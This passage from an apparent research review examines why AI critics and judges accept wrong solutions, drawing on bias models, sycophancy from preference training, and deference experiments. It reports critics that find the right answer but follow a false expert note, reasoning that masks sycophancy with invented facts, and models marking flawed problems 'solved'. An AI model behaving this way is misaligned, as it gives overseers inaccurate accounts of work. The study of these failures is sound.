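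Weak critics can also reject too many solutions. Skywork-PRM-1.5B, a small model that scores each step of a solution, accepted only 11.8 percent of the correct solutions in Hard2Verify and 6.8 percent of the wrong ones. The rates suggest that it judged only 17 correct solutions, so they are imprecise. The model was poor at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and it rejected so many partly because a single bad step was enough to reject a solution.

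Harder problems can also make critics reject more correct solutions, as happened in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, whereas weak critics in Hard2Verify accepted nearly everything. The way a critic checks could explain the difference. A critic that solves a hard problem itself and gets the wrong answer may reject a correct solution because the two answers differ. A proof often has no final answer to compare, so a critic that cannot follow the argument may accept it.

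### What a reference answer changes

Giving critics a reference answer makes checking easier. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that, on 500 test pairs, a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Relevant background knowledge without the reference raised it to 0.852. Many of the judge's errors therefore came from a lack of information.

Part of the gain from the reference comes from simple matching, because a correct answer may repeat it. With the reference, the judge wrongly flagged 4.4 percent of correct answers. That rate and the balanced accuracy together imply that it still accepted about 12 percent of wrong ones, so its remaining errors still leaned toward acceptance.

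The same paper found that references could make judging worse when several outputs were acceptable. On 310 summaries, a judge that saw a reference summary flagged more correct sentences as errors, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

Judging against references can make critics too strict instead of too lenient. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 624 answers to open-ended questions and found that judging them against references produced 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones. Most of the strict errors occurred where the references were incomplete. For 26 answers that counted as wrong under the references but that human annotators considered correct, judges who saw only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges who saw retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

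By contrast, Laddha and colleagues' best small judges still seemed to lean toward acceptance even though they had references. A reference makes checking easier, but a mismatch shows that the candidate is wrong only if the reference lists every acceptable answer. If it lists only some, a critic that treats every mismatch as an error will reject correct answers.

The improvement from references also does not rule out other causes of acceptance bias. A reference provides clear evidence against a wrong answer, so it would help a critic that normally accepts any answer it cannot fault.

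### Better generators make errors harder to catch

A critic's false acceptance rate can rise without any change in the critic. Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank when they kept the critic fixed and used a more capable generator. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' experiments, in which the share of errors caught fell from 68 to 17 percent.

Hard2Verify shows a similar but imperfect pattern. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors easiest to catch in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, which produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more entirely correct solutions than Gemini did. So how often a generator is right does not fully determine how hard its errors are to find.

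To see what Zhou and colleagues' rates could mean in practice, suppose a critic accepts 96 percent of correct solutions, whichever generator wrote them. The weaker generator is right 50 percent of the time and the stronger one 85 percent.

| Generator | Correct solutions accepted, per 100 attempts | Wrong solutions accepted, per 100 attempts | False acceptance rate | Accepted solutions that are correct |
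|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 48 | 16 | 32% | 75% |
| Stronger | 82 | 12 | 83% | 87% |

The stronger generator gives users fewer wrong solutions, but filtering with the critic raises its accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 25 for the weaker generator.

In this example, the critic requires as much evidence as before to accept a solution, but the wrong solutions are now more like correct ones. A critic that accepts most correct solutions will therefore also accept most of these wrong ones. Its inability to tell them apart favours acceptance here only because its threshold was already low enough to accept nearly all correct solutions.

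## Do critics accept whenever they find no flaw?

A critic has to return a verdict even when it can't follow a solution, and the verdict may depend on its procedure. If it searches for flaws and accepts the solution when it finds none, it will accept every wrong solution whose flaws it misses, even if it has no bias toward agreement or fluent text.

### A search that ends in acceptance

Let $q$ be the probability that the critic finds the real flaw in a wrong solution. Let $s$ be the probability that it raises a spurious flaw, in any solution, independently of whether it finds a real one. The critic rejects if it has raised either kind, so

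$$\text{false acceptance} = (1-q)(1-s), \qquad \text{false rejection} = s.$$

For example, if $q = 0.4$ and $s = 0.05$, the critic accepts 57 percent of wrong solutions and rejects 5 percent of correct ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.5 and a $c$ of about −0.9.

The two error rates are equal when $s = (1-q)/(2-q)$. The critic's bias therefore disappears when it faults 37.5 percent of correct solutions if $q = 0.4$, but only 9 percent if $q = 0.9$. A critic that follows this rule should lean toward acceptance when errors are hard to find, and can readily lean toward rejection when errors are easy to find.

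The model implies that $q = 1 - F/H$, where $H$ and $F$ are again the shares of correct and wrong solutions that a critic accepts. The table applies this formula to four results from earlier sections and two new ones. The new ones come from *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), in which open models checked step-by-step mathematics solutions without reasoning first.

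| Critic and material | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected ($s$) | Implied $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, steps of competition proofs | 89.9% | 1.6% | 9% |
| Typical critic of student feedback | about 75% | about 4% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, student feedback | 46.5% | 16.2% | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mathematics solutions | 9.2% | 18.5% | 89% |
| GPT-4o, short programs | 2.4% | 26.2% | 97% |
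| Ministral-3-14B, mathematics solutions | 3.1% | 69.1% | 90% |

Critics that find more real flaws also tend to raise more spurious ones, as you would expect if some critics object more readily. In a manual check of 50 correct solutions that Ministral had rejected, 41 of the rejections had no basis. In one, Ministral wrote that a calculation was correct but that "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent". Letting Qwen3.6-27B reason first cut its false rejection rate from 18.5 to 6.3 percent, so some spurious flaws come from hasty checking.

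The table doesn't confirm the model, because the model can fit any pair of rates in which a critic accepts a larger share of correct solutions than of wrong ones. The table also doesn't show why $s$ is so high for some critics. Better evidence comes from experiments that change what a critic expects or what it must do before accepting a solution.

### When accepting is the better bet

A critic may also accept a solution despite noticing something suspicious. As a second illustration, suppose it expects four correct solutions for every wrong one, then sees a step that is twice as common in wrong solutions as in correct ones. By Bayes's rule,

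$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{1}.$$

The solution is still more likely to be correct than wrong, so a critic will make fewer errors on average by accepting it. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the same policy will look like a bias toward acceptance.

Finding no flaw is evidence that a solution is correct, but only weak evidence if the search was shallow. If the search has a chance $q$ of finding a flaw in a wrong solution, finding none multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by $1/(1-q)$, or about 1.7 when $q$ is 0.4. If half of all solutions are correct, one that survives this search has a 62.5 percent chance of being correct, so the critic can sensibly accept it. If only a fifth are correct, the chance is about 29 percent, and the critic should reject the solution even though it found no flaw.

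Telling the critic how many solutions are correct would therefore change its threshold for accepting a solution if it weighs odds, but would have no effect if it follows the search rule mechanically.

Models do respond to such numbers on another task. In *Represented but misread* (2026), they judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and some prompts included a sentence giving the share of texts written by an AI. Including that sentence shifted $c$ by 0.42 on average, while $d'$ changed by 0.13, in no consistent direction. Models gave the stated share less weight than the paper's reference value before post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant), but five of the six model families gave it more weight afterward. It is still unknown whether critics treat a stated share of correct solutions the same way.

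Claims about a particular solution can also change what a critic expects. *Grounded but Not Immune* found that a note saying that a type of failure was present swayed critics far more than a note asking them to check for it. On four of five datasets, a note asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than a matching note asserting success. The search rule may explain this difference. If a critic accepts a solution because it has found no flaw, a report of one can overturn that verdict, whereas praise doesn't remove a flaw the critic has already found.

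### Telling critics to be strict or lenient

If acceptance is only a default, an instruction should be able to change it. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri told critics to be as lenient as possible, the false rejection rate fell by 13.9 percentage points for Ministral and 4.1 for Qwen3.6-27B. It also fell by 1.8 points for Qwen3.6-35B, but that drop could be chance. Telling critics to be strict raised Qwen3.6-35B's rate by 12.3 points. Two Gemma models barely responded to either instruction. These tests used only correct solutions, so they can't show whether the stricter critics also caught more errors.

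The strict and lenient instructions that Laddha and colleagues gave to small judges had less predictable effects. When Qwen3-4B gave one-word verdicts, its accuracy rose from 87.6 to 89.0 percent under the strict instruction and to 89.7 percent under the lenient one. If the instructions had only raised or lowered the threshold for accepting a solution, they should not both have improved accuracy, so at least one must have had another effect.

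A harsher prompt can also lower a judge's ratings, but lower ratings don't show that the judge has become more discerning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a University of Idaho blog post, Overton had GPT-OSS-120B rate explanations written by four models, including itself. The original prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, but average coherence scores were above 4.8 out of 5. Adding three lines that asked for a harsh but fair evaluator lowered the averages to between 3.6 and 4.5. There were no correct ratings to compare the scores with, so the harsher scores may be no more accurate.

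Models can also write such instructions for themselves. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that keep notes about a user between sessions. In some conversations, the user described a painful event and asked for kindness. In others, the user described a setback caused by feedback that had missed errors. The model wrote a note after each conversation, and the researchers loaded it into a new session where the model assessed work presented as the user's own.

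Notes asking for kindness made the models somewhat more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3 percent of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0 percent without a note, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 21.8 percent, up from 15.6. Claude Fable 5 failed to name the fallacy in 24.2 percent of flawed arguments, up from 18.7.

The notes about poor feedback had a much larger effect. Without a note, none of the five Claude models reported flaws in more than 4 percent of sound arguments. With one, Claude Fable 5 reported flaws in 53.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 64.5 percent. GPT-5.6 became only slightly more critical. The test included only 40 sound arguments, but the models also gave lower marks to fully correct olympiad proofs.

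About 92 percent of these notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, compared with 48 percent of the notes about kindness. This gap may explain some of the difference in effect. The results show that a model can easily go from accepting sound work to inventing flaws in it. They are weaker evidence about critics that review another model's work, because the models here may have been trying to give the feedback the user wanted.

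### Does earlier checking make a critic more lenient?

A critic that has just approved several solutions might be more likely to approve the next one. Mazaheri and Mazaheri report that Temkit's *AMEL* (2026) found that models' judgments drift in this way, toward the positive or negative tone of the preceding conversation, but their own experiment had a different result.

In one experiment, the critic's context included a completed task in which it had checked a different solution and then handled a request to repair it. The problem, solution and instructions for the new task stayed the same. Compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length, the earlier check lowered the false rejection rate by 2.8 to 11.5 points for all three models under all five wordings of the instructions.

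The critics also became slightly more willing to accept wrong solutions. Ministral's false acceptance rate rose from 3.1 percent with no earlier exchange to 4.3 percent, while its false rejection rate fell by 6.5 points. After correction for multiple tests, the shift in $c$ toward acceptance remained statistically significant in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and wording, and no change in $d'$ was significant, although the experiment was less sensitive to changes in $d'$.

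However, the earlier solution did not have to be correct for the critic to become more lenient. Ministral's false rejections fell by a further 4 to 6 points after an exchange in which it found and repaired a real error. A critic that was estimating how many solutions were correct should have become more suspicious after seeing a wrong one. The other two models did not show this effect consistently, and for one of them most of the supposed repairs still ended by declaring the solution correct. For one of the Gemma models that had not responded to instructions, an earlier check slightly raised the false rejection rate instead of lowering it.

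### Is "yes" simply the easier answer?

People answering surveys tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which is known as acquiescence. If language models had the same tendency, the wording of the question "Is this solution correct?" would by itself make them more likely to accept a solution.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal documents. One version of the questions listed both options, for example "What kind of clause is this?" with the choices "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. The table shows the English results, converted to percentages.

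| Model | Chose the first option when both were named | "Yes" to the plain question | "Yes, I agree" | "Yes, I disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% |

Rephrasing the choice as a yes-or-no question made every model less likely to endorse the first option. Braun concludes that models lean toward "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

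The answers to the disagreement question don't fit that conclusion well. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the models chose the second option, but "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first. A consistent model would either agree or disagree with each statement, so the last two columns should add up to 100 percent. They nearly do for GPT-4o, but for the other four models they add up to between 120 and 130 percent. Those four models therefore showed acquiescence, because they said "yes" to both questions more often than they said "no" to both.

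The plain question most resembles a critic's task, and the models leaned toward "no" on it. A general preference for "yes" is therefore an unlikely cause of acceptance bias. But Braun used only one wording for each version, and the models may have chosen the first option so often partly because it always came first.

Asking critics both "Is this solution correct?" and "Is this solution wrong?" would test the idea directly. A critic that accepts whenever it finds no flaw should accept the same solutions under both questions, but one that favours "yes" should accept more under the first question than under the second.

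*FramingQA* (2026) uses a similar design for ordinary questions, naming either the right answer or a wrong one, in plain and negated forms. Its strictest score counts a case only if the model answers every version correctly.

Judgments of honesty show a default more clearly. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) asked four models whether texts were truthful or deceptive. With simple prompts, they labelled too many texts truthful. The paper questions whether text alone reveals deception. If it doesn't, the models had almost no evidence to use, and their answers mostly show how they respond when they find no sign of a lie. Prompts to reason step by step made smaller models more likely to answer "deceptive", perhaps because a longer search turned up more spurious signs, but larger models still called most texts truthful. Spotting a lie is a different task from checking a solution, so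 this supports the search rule only by analogy.

### Rejecting whatever lacks confirmation

A critic that looks for proof that a solution is right, and rejects the solution if it finds none, has the opposite bias. Suppose it finds a valid proof for a correct solution with probability 0.4 and, independently, finds a spurious proof for any solution with probability 0.05. It then rejects 57 percent of correct solutions and accepts 5 percent of wrong ones. These are the error rates from the first illustration with the two kinds of error swapped, although the critic is no better or worse at checking.

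Some of the critics that judged restaurant recommendations for Chen and colleagues seem to have rejected recommendations they could not confirm. Their instructions told them to verify the assistant's claims against the evidence before deciding, which puts the burden of proof on the recommendation. With labelled reviews, the number of correct recommendations rejected for lack of confirmation rose from 11 to 22 for MiniMax M2.5 and from 3 to 15 for Qwen3-Next-80B as the generator's account of its work went from absent to most elaborate. The number did not increase for the two Claude models, which had the same instructions, so whether a critic rejects unconfirmed recommendations by default depends on the model as well as the prompt.

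A strict default is worthwhile only when missed errors are much worse than false rejections. With unlabelled reviews, the more elaborate accounts eliminated the few remaining false acceptances but caused many more false rejections. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of correct and wrong recommendations, the benefit matches the harm only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false rejection.

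## Has preference training taught critics to agree?

A critic may also accept a wrong solution because its training has taught it to agree. Many chat models endorse their users' mistaken beliefs, a habit that researchers call sycophancy, and preference training is a likely cause. If models carry this habit into reviewing, they might approve whatever solution someone shows them. The explanation depends on four links:

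1. Raters sometimes prefer an agreeable response to a correct one. There is evidence for this, but the effect is small and uneven.
2. Reward models, which developers train to predict raters' choices, pick up the preference. Researchers have shown this for a large minority of the prompts they tested.
3. Training a chat model to earn high rewards makes it agree with users more often. Theory and comparisons of checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) support this.
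4. The habit extends to a solution that no user has endorsed. This is still largely an assumption.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence for the first link. It analyses hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two responses, and uses a regression to find which features of a response predicted the choice. With other features equal, raters somewhat favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. They also favoured truthful responses. The data therefore reward both agreement and truth, and the regression alone doesn't show which one raters prefer when the user is wrong.

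*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined hh-rlhf and two other datasets, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Raters preferred slightly more validating responses on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. When the user is right, raters who prefer agreement may just be rewarding accuracy, so the average preference for agreement overstates how often they reward a model for endorsing a mistake.

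The effect on critics also depends on why raters prefer agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that raters may find agreement kinder to the user or may share the user's misconception. Rewarding kindness could teach a model to support whoever is speaking, and a critic might then support the author of a solution too. Rewarding shared misconceptions would teach the model those misconceptions, so a critic would accept common mistakes but not mistakes in general. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when raters judge responses to their own prompts, because any mistaken belief in the prompt is then their own.

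### How a small taste for agreement enters the reward

A reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. It learns from pairs in which a rater preferred one response, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry model, training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The loss falls as the score of the preferred response rises above the other score. When raters disagree, the two scores settle at a distance that reproduces the split. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers a response that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the agreeing response ends up ahead by

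$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Indifferent raters ($p = 0.5$) leave no gap, while a slight taste for agreement ($p = 0.55$) gives a gap of 0.20.

Developers then train the chat model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. In the idealized version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, a setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training favours high rewards. If all agreeing responses earn one reward and all correcting responses earn another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the agreeing reward minus the correcting reward. The table uses invented starting rates of agreement to show the effect of the 55 percent preference.

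| Agreement before training | After training with $\beta = 5$ | After training with $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 20% | 41% | 65% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% |

Preference training can turn a very slight preference for agreement in the data into frequent agreement, but only if the model was already unsure. A model that almost always corrected the mistake before training still does so afterwards. Learned agreement should therefore be strongest on problems the model cannot check, which makes it hard to distinguish from agreement that comes only from being unable to check.

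Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without preference training making it more common. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing responses with the same correction. Nine of them beat the correction 60 percent of the time, and the tenth beats it only 1 percent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 percent of comparisons, but the agreeing responses' average reward is about 0.09 lower than the correction's, because the tenth response's large deficit outweighs the small advantages of the other nine. Mild training on this reward would make agreement slightly less common.

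Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Correction scored higher on the rest, so the models had not learned to reward agreement in general.

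The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more responses to choose from, agreement rose on prompts where agreeing earned a higher reward than not agreeing, and fell on the others. This result was likely because they had sorted the prompts by that difference in reward, although they had measured it on another model's responses. A comparison of two checkpoints is better evidence for the third link. The checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback agreed with users' mistakes more often than the checkpoint from before that training.

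### Approving failed runs without a user's opinion

In these experiments a user has expressed a belief, but a critic usually sees another model's solution without any opinion about it. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) studied critics in that position in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. Each critic saw a task on a website or desktop computer and the screenshots and actions from an agent's attempt. It then labelled the attempt a success, a partial success or a failure, and the last two labels counted as rejection. Scripts determined the correct verdicts for about 1,300 attempts by checking the final state of the website or computer.

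All fourteen critics leaned towards acceptance. They accepted between 22 and 66 percent of failed attempts and rejected between 4 and 20 percent of successful ones. The table shows five of the critics, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the two-step method the paper is named after.

| Critic | Failed attempts accepted | Successful attempts rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22% → 13% | 14% → 15% | 1.9 → 2.2 | −0.2 → 0.0 |
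| GPT-4.1 | 36% → 22% | 10% → 13% | 1.6 → 1.9 | −0.5 → −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% → 24% | 6% → 12% | 1.7 → 1.9 | −0.7 → −0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% → 35% | 4% → 8% | 1.5 → 1.8 | −1.0 → −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% → 49% | 4% → 10% | 1.3 → 1.3 | −1.1 → −0.6 |

Andrade and colleagues call this pattern "agreement bias" and suggest that preference training may be one cause. They did not compare models from before and after that training, so the cause remains uncertain. The critics also had little to agree with, because their input left out the text the agents had written. The bias was worse when the critic was weaker or the agent was stronger. We would expect this if critics were unable to check the agents' work, but not if they had a habit of agreeing, unless they fell back on that habit only when unsure.

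On web tasks, a critic that had to choose between success and failure accepted 64 percent of failed attempts, while one that could also choose "partial success" accepted 53 percent. If preference training makes critics agreeable, they might reject more attempts when they can use a milder label than "failure". But many failed attempts do complete part of the task, so "partial success" may be the accurate description.

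### What the two-step method changes

In the first step, the critic sees only the task and the opening screenshot and describes what doing the task properly would involve. In the second, it judges the attempt with this description in view. The method raised $c$ for all fourteen critics, by 0.1 to 0.5, and $d'$ for thirteen of them, by up to 0.4. So all the critics became stricter, and most also became somewhat better at telling success from failure.

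Feedback from a two-step critic raised the share of tasks an agent completed in VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, from 45 percent without a critic to 54 percent. Feedback from an ordinary critic raised it to 46 percent.

In the second step, the critic still sees the same attempt and answers the same question, but it already has a standard that doesn't come from the attempt. Nothing in this step makes agreement less attractive, so the method's success doesn't confirm that critics are too agreeable. It does fit *anchoring*, in which a shown answer shapes the critic's idea of what a good answer would be. For example, an agent that had to buy the cheapest product in a category searched for the product and put the first result in the basket. These actions look sensible to someone who starts from them, but someone who has first listed the steps the task requires will notice that the agent never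 sorted by price.

The search rule from the previous section, that a critic accepts whenever it finds no flaw, gives a similar explanation. A list of steps lets the critic find omissions, so it will accept fewer failed attempts.

The content of the description seems to matter more than the critic's commitment to it. Writing the description could also commit the critic to a standard and so counter any tendency to agree, but descriptions by other models worked too, even when those models were weaker than the critic. The content may need to be specific. With general rubrics written for the benchmark, the critic accepted 47 percent of failed web attempts, compared with 29 percent with the two-step method, while the rate of false rejections was almost the same.

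Researchers could separate anchoring from a shallow search by showing the critic the same description only after it has read the attempt. If the description works just as well then, the order doesn't matter and anchoring is not the main problem.

Some of the extra false rejections under the two-step method may be reasonable. If an agent happens to buy the cheapest item without comparing prices, the scripts pass it, but a two-step critic may reject the attempt because nothing in it shows that the item was the cheapest.

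### Whom do models defer to?

Models may agree with people more readily than with other models. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 models about 42,600 factual questions, each with a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none. They worded the suggestions in 21 ways. Without a suggestion, the models answered about 57 percent of the questions correctly. When a user wrote "We think the answer is X" and X was wrong, accuracy fell to 28 percent.

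That figure probably exaggerates the models' deference, because the prompt then included the question "What do we think the answer is?", which it had just answered. The next most harmful wording, which attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points.

Another of the wordings, "ChatGPT said that the answer is X", most resembles a solution under review. Among the outside sources, which also included friends, experts and an article, attributing the suggestion to ChatGPT raised accuracy least when it was right and did relatively little harm when it was wrong. Seo and colleagues infer that models are more sceptical of other AI systems. If so, deference to users would carry over only weakly to solutions by other models. But answering a question with a hint differs from judging a finished solution. All 14 models had also already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment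 cannot show where their deference came from.

*Grounded but Not Immune* found a similar order of influence in actual critics. Four critics with tools for inspecting an agent's work were shown a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40 percent of the verdicts that the critics otherwise got right. An offhand remark from someone who said they had "only skimmed" the run reversed about one in ten. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes attributed to an expert had the largest effect, and notes attributed to another language-model judge had the smallest.

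The note had the most influence when it appeared in the critic's instructions or in a final message from the user, and about half as much when the researchers inserted it into the agent's run as one of the assistant's own messages. The fourth link could work through this weaker effect, since most solutions claim to be correct, if only by presenting an answer. But the difference also suggests that critics give such claims less weight than the same words from the person who asked for the review.

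Deference can also lead critics to reject sound work, and both these false notes and the notes about users in Liang and colleagues' experiment could push models that way. A critic that tries to please the person who asked for a review will be harsh if that person seems to want harshness. Agreement-seeking would make critics accept work in ordinary reviews only if they assumed that people want to hear good news, or tried to please the generator instead.

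A one-line instruction to ignore earlier reviews and reach an independent conclusion reduced the share of the critic's correct verdicts that those reviews overturned from 18 to 5 percent. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the reviews corrected, from 30 to 12 percent.

### Errors that models notice but do not report

If preference training has taught critics to agree, some critics should detect an error and still approve the solution. A critic that cannot check the work would not detect the error. Evidence that critics detect errors they don't report would therefore support learned agreement, although other causes could produce the same behaviour.

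*Grounded but Not Immune* provides the clearest evidence from critics. It examined verdicts that critics reversed after receiving a note that stated a verdict. A panel of three models compared each reversal with the critic's original run. In 67 and 75 percent of the harmful reversals by the two Claude critics, the critic investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then gave the note's verdict anyway. These critics also changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated longer, so too little investigation doesn't explain the pattern. The two open-weight critics more often stopped early or made up supporting evidence. Because all these reversals depended on an outside note, they don't show that critics suppress their doubts when nobody has given an opinion.

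Whether a model reports an error also depends on the request. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models false statements in five languages. One prompt asked whether the statement was true. In the others, a student asked for study resources on it, or a professor asked for academic papers. Most models objected less often when asked for information than when asked to verify the statement. Across the information requests, 65.3 percent of responses contained some objection, and 29.4 percent mixed an objection with praise or confirmation. Models also objected less often to statements attributed to a textbook than to those attributed to a friend.

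Critics get the verification prompt, which drew more objections, so the gap better explains why an assistant might build on a user's mistake than why a critic would approve one. The gap could matter more when someone asks a model to improve or summarize a solution and then treats the lack of an objection as approval.

Models can even state that a problem is flawed and still report it as solved. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of these, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and reported "solved".

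In one problem, a gauge shows that the left end of a beam moved down, but the rest of the data imply that this end lifted off its support. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction and calculated the answer without the gauge reading. Eight of the 11 replies dealt with this type of problem, so the finding covers a narrower range of problems than the total implies.

These replies may have a cause other than a tendency to agree. The model may have treated solving a repaired problem as more useful than giving up, and "cannot solve" is an odd label for a problem it can repair. Yang and Wang retested four models, this time offering the status "flawed" and asking for an explanation of the defect. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

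These models were solving problems rather than judging solutions, but a critic could make a similar choice. It might notice an error in a proof, see how to repair it and call the proof correct. This would produce false acceptances even without a bias toward agreement. Older models in the same experiment failed in a more basic way. In 14 of the 30 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out a check that should have exposed the flaw, but it drew the wrong conclusion each time.

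### Reasoning can hide deference

A critic's reasoning does not always reveal why it agreed. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions for which a user or "a Stanford professor" had suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one attributed to the professor.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
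|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models also gave in more often when their original answer had been wrong. For o3-mini without reasoning, the rate rose from 21.8 to 34.8 percent. This fits the idea that learned agreement matters most when a model is unsure.

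When reasoning moved a model towards the suggested answer, it often supported that answer with contradictions, miscalculations or invented facts. Its length, grammar and tone were much like those of reasoning written without a suggestion. Feng and colleagues describe this as reasoning that masks sycophancy. But in any single case, the model may have reached the suggested answer through an ordinary mistake, without trying to agree.

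Andrade and colleagues also saw critics write reasoning that justified failed attempts even when the prompt contained no suggestion. A fluent defence of a wrong solution therefore does not prove that the critic was deferring to someone.

### Which stage of training changes a model's verdicts?

Preference training is only one part of post-training, so a difference between a raw model and a finished assistant cannot by itself show what preference training did. Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward in that stage depends on whether the answer is correct, not on raters' preferences. If false acceptances rise after this kind of training, as the next section discusses, raters' preference for agreement is not the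 direct cause.

*Represented but misread* tested whether models can tell AI texts from human ones, and it separated some of these stages. On average, $d'$ was 0.34 lower for the finished models' answers than for those of the six raw models they came from. For three of the raw models, developers had released checkpoints from each stage, and most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning. On textbook summaries, OLMo 2's $d'$ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at that stage. It was −0.46 after preference training and −0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. (A negative $d'$ means the model judged human texts more AI-like than AI texts.) On short chat messages, however, one version of OLMo 3 got worse mainly during preference training.

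Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity separated human from AI summaries almost perfectly, while the models' own answers were mostly close to chance or worse. But classifiers that used only word frequencies did equally well, so this result shows that the texts contained usable clues, not that the models had identified who wrote them and failed to report it.

Training had the opposite effect on a task closer to a critic's, in which models had to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Before post-training, several models answered poorly, although classifiers could tell from their internal activity whether a statement was true. Their answers were much more accurate after post-training. Post-training can therefore improve verdicts as well as worsen them. Since $d'$ does not measure a model's bias towards answering "true", neither result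 shows whether any stage of training increased that bias.

Another experiment shows that a small amount of training can redirect a model's judgment. The base OLMo 2 model was trained on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 extra examples of judging whether a human or an AI had written a news text. Adding correctly labelled examples improved the model's later answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but reversed its ranking of chat messages, where the signs of AI authorship were different.

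By analogy, a model could learn to approve solutions before any preference training, by imitating conversations in which reviewers mostly approve. Raters' preferences might still affect it indirectly, because developers can use the output of preference-trained models as examples to imitate.

Testing the fourth link requires the same kind of comparison, but with solutions instead of texts. If preference training teaches critics to agree, $c$ should be lower in the checkpoint after that stage than in the one before it when both judge the same correct and wrong solutions and the prompt contains no user opinion.

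## Do critics and generators make the same mistakes?

A critic with no learned habit of agreeing can still accept a wrong solution because it shares the generator's misconception. If both models have wrongly learned that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, the critic will not flag a solution for relying on this. A critic with a habit of agreeing should accept errors of any kind, but one that only shares the generator's misconceptions should accept mainly the errors it would have made itself.

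### How matching answers can favour acceptance

A critic might solve each problem itself and accept the candidate only if the two answers match. In an example with invented numbers, each question has one correct option and three wrong ones, and the generator and the critic each get 30 percent of the questions wrong.

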